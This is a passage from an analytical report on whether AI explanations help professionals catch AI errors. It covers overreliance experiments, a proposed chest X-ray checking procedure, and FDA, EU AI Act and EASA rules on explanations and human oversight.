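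The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic information, so these people were not just avoiding extra reading. An explanation that revealed discrimination could make them feel obliged to reject a profitable recommendation, and people who saw such explanations were more likely to override the AI.

By contrast, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher pay for right answers reduced overreliance in hard mazes. Checking the maze could only help people earn the bonus, whereas reading about the loan could give them a reason to forgo it. A hospital that pays radiologists per scan creates a similar conflict, because they lose money when they take time to check a doubt raised by an explanation. It would do better to pay for the time spent on checks.

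In Chan's second experiment, an AI rated a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the reason, and were then told that the borrower had spent the time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because it would show whether the AI had treated a harmless gap as a risk, yet participants offered 25.6% less for it. They offered 23.7% more only after someone had led them through the reasoning.

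Training could use example cases to show staff when an explanation is worth opening. For instance, if an AI rates a patient as high risk and the doctor knows that the patient has just run up the stairs, the doctor has a reason to open the explanation and check whether a fast heart rate produced the rating.

### A procedure for reading chest X-rays

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The following procedure combines deciding first, reliability information and easy access to evidence. The timings are assumptions, since none of these experiments timed the steps in a hospital.

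1. The doctor reads the image and records "yes", "no" or "unsure" before the AI's answer appears. The doctor has to read the image anyway, so only the recording takes extra time.
2. The screen shows the AI's answer and how often it has been right on similar cases.
3. If the two disagree, the doctor is unsure or the figure is low, the doctor opens the evidence for both answers. This includes the marked edge of the lung and any earlier X-ray. If the question remains open, the doctor orders another scan or asks a colleague.

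| Step | Extra time when used | Share of cases | Average per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record an answer first | 8 seconds | 100% | 8 seconds |
| Read the AI's answer and record | 5 seconds | 100% | 5 seconds |
| Examine evidence for both answers | 60 seconds | 20% | 12 seconds |
| Total | | | 25 seconds |

For 100 X-rays, this takes about 42 minutes, plus the time for any further scans or consultations. Making doctors wait 30 seconds for each answer would take 50 minutes, and Buçinca and colleagues found no sign that waiting works better than deciding first.

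Whether the time is well spent depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the procedure reduces overreliance by 16 percentage points, as cognitive forcing did with the meals. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the hospital will spend about 52 minutes to prevent one accepted error. If the AI is wrong in 0.2% of cases, it will spend nearly 22 hours. For a very accurate AI, it may be better to use cognitive forcing only in the cases where it is most likely to change the decision, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest.

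The evidence is weakest for the reliability figure in the second step. It comes from people guessing incomes, and a high figure could make a confident error more convincing. The hospital should therefore require a check when the figure is low, but never cancel a check because the figure is high. If it finds that most of the AI's past mistakes had high figures, it should leave the figures out.

The procedure also does not catch the error when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake and the figure is high. To find those errors, the hospital would have to check a sample of cases where the two agreed against later scans or a second doctor's reading.

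Staff also need enough time to follow the steps. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases. A countdown did not make the bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the bias hurt participants' performance more. If the hospital adds 42 minutes of checking to a full shift without reducing the number of X-rays, doctors may click "unsure" or copy the AI's last answer to get to the next image.

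## Do safety rules treat explanations as a safeguard, and should they?

US and European rules treat explanations partly as a safeguard, on the theory that professionals who can see the basis for an AI's advice can catch its mistakes. The main rules on explanations don't require developers to show that explanations have this effect. In the United States, giving doctors enough information to review the advice can exempt software from regulation as a medical device.

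### The US exemption for advice that doctors can review

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law passed in 2016, exempts some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, then doesn't review the software before it goes on sale. Software has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces.
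2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or recommends options.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for its advice independently, so that they don't rely primarily on that advice.

Because of the first condition, software that reads X-rays or photographs of moles is a device however well it explains its results. The exemption matters more for software that works from written records, as many language-model tools do. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, although FDA chooses not to enforce device rules for some low-risk products.

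The fourth condition depends on what the developer intends, not on how doctors use the software. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends ways to meet this condition but isn't legally binding. FDA wants developers to describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, including the results of validation studies. The software should also show which facts about the patient it used and which were missing, with the most useful information first.

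The required disclosure goes well beyond a paragraph of reasons, and some of it would help doctors check the advice. But the condition can also make an explanation a substitute for outside review. In one of FDA's examples, software uses mammogram reports and other records to suggest follow-up options. FDA would regulate it as a device because the developer hasn't adequately disclosed its inputs, the details of its training and test data, or the main factors behind each recommendation. If the developer disclosed all this, the software would presumably qualify for the exemption, although its advice would be no more accurate.

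The FDA recognises the risk of automation bias. It considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, but not whether an explanation could make wrong advice more convincing. Developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases".

### Urgent decisions and the 2026 changes

FDA says software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its advice. For example, software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease might avoid device regulation, but the same software would not if it predicted a heart attack in the next 24 hours. This limit is sensible because someone with only seconds to act can barely read an explanation, let alone check it. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still hasn't explained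 which decisions count as urgent.

FDA's 2022 guidance placed the limit on urgent decisions under the third condition. The new version, published on 6 January 2026, moved both urgency and the level of automation to the fourth. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* interprets the removal of urgency from the third condition as a loosening of the rules, but Covington concludes that FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged. FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January after deleting leftover references to urgency under the third condition.

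FDA has also changed how it treats software that gives a single specific answer rather than a set of options, and this change may matter more. Such software still fails the third condition, but FDA now says it won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* lists this policy as new. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and past treatment. But the software may be wrong that there is only one good option, and a doctor who sees no alternatives has less reason to think of them.

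Ranked lists aren't necessarily safer. The FDA accepts them under the third condition, but radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues accepted most of the wrong diagnoses that appeared at the top of such a list.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices. Three of its articles deal with explanations or overreliance.

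| Article | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developers must make a system clear enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Developers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Organisations must explain certain decisions to the people they significantly affect | 2 August 2026 |

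The dates for Articles 13 and 14 come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The earlier date applies to systems used in listed areas, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and the later one applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The amendments did not change the wording of any of the three articles.

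Articles 13 and 14 therefore do not apply yet, and some systems may never have to comply. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where existing product laws offer equal protection, so that parts of the two articles need not apply to some products, possibly including medical devices.

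Article 13 requires developers to provide instructions that cover a system's accuracy and limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to explain its output. It doesn't require an explanation for every answer, so a hospital could comply with the Act while using a system that gives no reasons for individual diagnoses.

Article 14 is the only one of the three that mentions automation bias, but it relies heavily on people being aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI. The 2026 amendments also weakened the Act's separate training duty, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee a particular level of it.

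Article 86 serves a different purpose, because the person affected by a decision gets the explanation after the decision is made. It covers only systems in the listed areas, so it could help a patient whom triage software had sent to the back of the queue, but usually not one whom X-ray software had misdiagnosed. The amendments didn't postpone Article 86, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right to an explanation before then.

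### What aviation regulators ask for

The AI Act mostly leaves aviation to its own safety laws, but future aviation rules on AI must take the Act's requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far published guidance and proposals.

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA distinguishes the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those for pilots and air traffic controllers. An explanation for a pilot should be clear, valid and available on request, and should help the pilot judge whether the AI's decision is appropriate. It should suit the pilot's expertise and the time available, so in an emergency it should be short or come afterwards. The system should separately warn the pilot when conditions become unsafe for the AI to operate in. This warning could help even if the AI's explanation sounds convincing.

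One of EASA's examples is an assistant that suggests where to divert a flight. It is much like the planning software that suggested a poor route to airline pilots in the experiment by Layton and colleagues. EASA expects explanations to support this kind of decision, but its pages on explanations include no test of whether pilots would reject a bad suggestion.

EASA also treats increasing trust as one purpose of an explanation. It suggests that people who trust a system might accept less detail, although they may most need a reason to check. EASA does recognise that an explanation that reveals a malfunction won't increase trust, and that this doesn't mean the explanation has failed.

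Aviation has one advantage over medicine here, because certification rules for large aeroplanes already require flight decks to help prevent crew errors and help crews manage those that still occur. EASA considers these rules a valid starting point for AI that assists pilots, but it found no equivalent requirements for the design of air traffic control equipment.

EASA proposed more detailed AI specifications in November 2025. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper for comment (EASA, 2026).

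In a paper presented to aviation regulators in September, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough. It suggests that organisations may not need to prove an AI tool reliable if they fully and independently verify its output. This condition is safer than FDA's exemption, which depends only on whether a doctor could review the advice, but it would be hard to meet in a cockpit or a busy clinic.

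### Who is responsible when a doctor can't check?

In 2024, the national federation of US medical boards, which license and discipline physicians, published a policy on AI. The federation wrote that the physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur" (quoted in Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). It accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how an AI reached its advice, but still expects them to interpret that advice and justify the decision.

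It makes sense to hold the physician responsible, because the physician can examine the patient, order tests and refuse to use the AI, and because a patient needs someone who can't simply blame the software. But it is fair to blame a physician for missing an error only if they had a realistic chance of finding it.

Ashoo, a physician, divides checking an AI's answer into three steps. A physician has to confirm that the AI's sources exist and contain what the AI claims, that it has interpreted them correctly, and that its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. The first step is straightforward, but the others can take as much work as answering the question without AI.

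Suppose an AI cites four studies for each recommendation, and a physician needs three minutes to check each study. At one recommendation per patient, checking the citations for 20 patients would take four hours a day, not counting the time needed to judge whether the studies apply to those patients. Few physicians could do this much checking, so a policy that requires it mostly determines who gets blamed for errors.

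Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the statements GPT-4o had made up. They did no better when the stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors might notice more. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a policy that relies on the clinician's review.

Holding physicians responsible can also give developers less reason to make their systems' advice easy to check, and hospitals less reason to pay for the time to check it. A fairer rule would judge physicians by what they could have checked with the time and evidence they had, and would hold developers and hospitals responsible for providing both.

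### Would validation protect patients better?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that AI explanations of individual cases give doctors false reassurance. A heat map may highlight the part of a lung where pneumonia would appear, but it doesn't show what the AI detected there. Doctors may assume the AI detected whatever they would have looked for themselves.

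They want to rely on validation instead, which means testing a system thoroughly on many patients, including patients at hospitals that didn't supply its training data. Doctors already accept this kind of evidence for medicines. They prescribe paracetamol because trials and long experience show that it works, although scientists don't fully understand how. Explanations could still help developers and auditors find faults.

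The commercial sepsis model that missed most cases supports their argument, because researchers discovered its failures by comparing its predictions with patient outcomes, not by reading explanations.

But validation can't show which patients a good system is wrong about. It can also miss a fault if the test hospitals all share its cause, such as the mark that portable scanners leave on images of their sickest patients.

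The best reply in defense of Ghassemi and colleagues is that explanations usually don't identify those patients either. In the X-ray and skin cancer experiments, text explanations did the most harm when they gave good reasons for wrong answers. With validation, a hospital can at least estimate how many errors to expect and decide whether to use the system.

### Would simpler models be better?

Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, also distrusts explanations of opaque models but proposes a different remedy, which is to replace those models with interpretable ones. If an explanation matched a model's behaviour in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model 90% of the time, a doctor can't tell whether the current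 patient is in the other 10%.

Rudin recommends models whose whole calculation people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score. In one example, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system whose workings are secret. Rudin argues that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure.

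Suppose a hospital uses a points score to predict which patients will deteriorate, and the score adds three points for low blood pressure. A nurse who knows that the cuff was loose can see that the reading caused the high score, measure the blood pressure again and correct the result. With an opaque model, the nurse would have to trust a separate explanation of what caused the high score.

This argument is strong for risk scores but weaker for images and written records. Rudin points to image models that compare parts of a picture with examples they have learned, but a doctor would still have to judge whether two patches of lung were alike in a way that mattered. For written records, nobody has built a language model whose whole calculation a doctor could follow.

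People can also overlook the mistakes of a simple model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see how a model predicted apartment prices were worse at correcting its large errors, possibly because they had too much information to take in. Ghassemi and colleagues could fairly tell Rudin that a transparent model needs validation as much as an opaque one does. Rudin's best reply is that a hospital can validate a transparent model too, and has little reason to buy an opaque one if the transparent one performs equally well.

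### The case for keeping explanations

Hildt reviews several reasons for explaining medical AI. Explanations may help people find bias, assign responsibility and involve patients in decisions about their care, and these benefits don't depend on a doctor catching the AI's mistakes at the bedside.

One of Hildt's cases also challenges the view that validation is enough. Researchers in Copenhagen developed an AI that listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised more cases than human dispatchers, and faster. In a randomised trial on live calls, however, dispatchers who received its alerts didn't recognise significantly more cases than those without them. They seem to have disregarded many of the alerts, which came without reasons. Amann and colleagues, whose analysis Hildt discusses, suggest that explanations could have made dispatchers more willing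 to act on them.

The AI was accurate enough to help, so the problem may have been that dispatchers relied on it too little. But nobody tested whether explanations would have solved this. The AI's alerts were correct less often than the dispatchers' own judgements, so the dispatchers had some reason to be wary. If explanations had only made them follow more alerts, ambulances would also have gone to more people who didn't need them.

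The defence of explanations is stronger when someone wants to contest a decision. For example, a patient might be refused a transplant because of a false record of heavy drinking. Validating the model won't reveal that mistake, because the model is working as designed.

Rudin's objection applies here too, since an explanation of an opaque model may name the wrong factor. This is a good reason to prefer a transparent model for decisions that people have a right to contest. Consent is less demanding, because a patient deciding whether to let an AI help plan their treatment mainly needs to know what it will do, how often it is wrong and who will check it.

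Explanations therefore have a legitimate place in the law, but they should not replace validation. Ghassemi and colleagues have the better argument on this point, and the US exemption is open to their criticism. The FDA asks developers to describe their validation studies to doctors, but no regulator checks the quality of those studies before exempt software goes on sale.

### Do any of the rules test users' errors?

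FDA's guidance on the exemption, the three AI Act articles and EASA's objectives for explanations don't require anyone to compare users' errors with and without an explanation. The AI Act requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures they set in advance, and a regulator could interpret this to include users' errors. The kind of usability testing FDA mentions could include cases where the software gives wrong advice, but a developer might test only whether doctors understand the screen.

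Some rules for regulated devices go further. US regulations for software that helps radiologists assess suspected cancers require evidence that it improves their performance. This tests people working with AI, which isn't required for exempt software. But the test assesses the product as a whole, so it can't show what the explanation contributed. Average performance can also hide harm, as it did for members of the public in the skin cancer experiment.

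A test that compared doctors with and without an explanation would need to include many cases of wrong AI advice. Suppose doctors accept 40% of wrong advice without an explanation, and a regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. By a standard calculation, each group would need to make about 384 decisions on wrong advice. If each doctor saw ten cases of wrong advice, each group would need 39 doctors, or somewhat more because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

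Developers could reasonably object that they update language models often and that a result for one version may not hold for the next. A regulator could therefore require the full test only before the first sale and after any major change to the model or the way it explains its answers, with hospitals checking samples of accepted advice in between. Repeating the full test after every minor update would be excessive. FDA could start with the exemption by asking developers to show that doctors who can review the basis for the software's advice reject enough of its mistakes.
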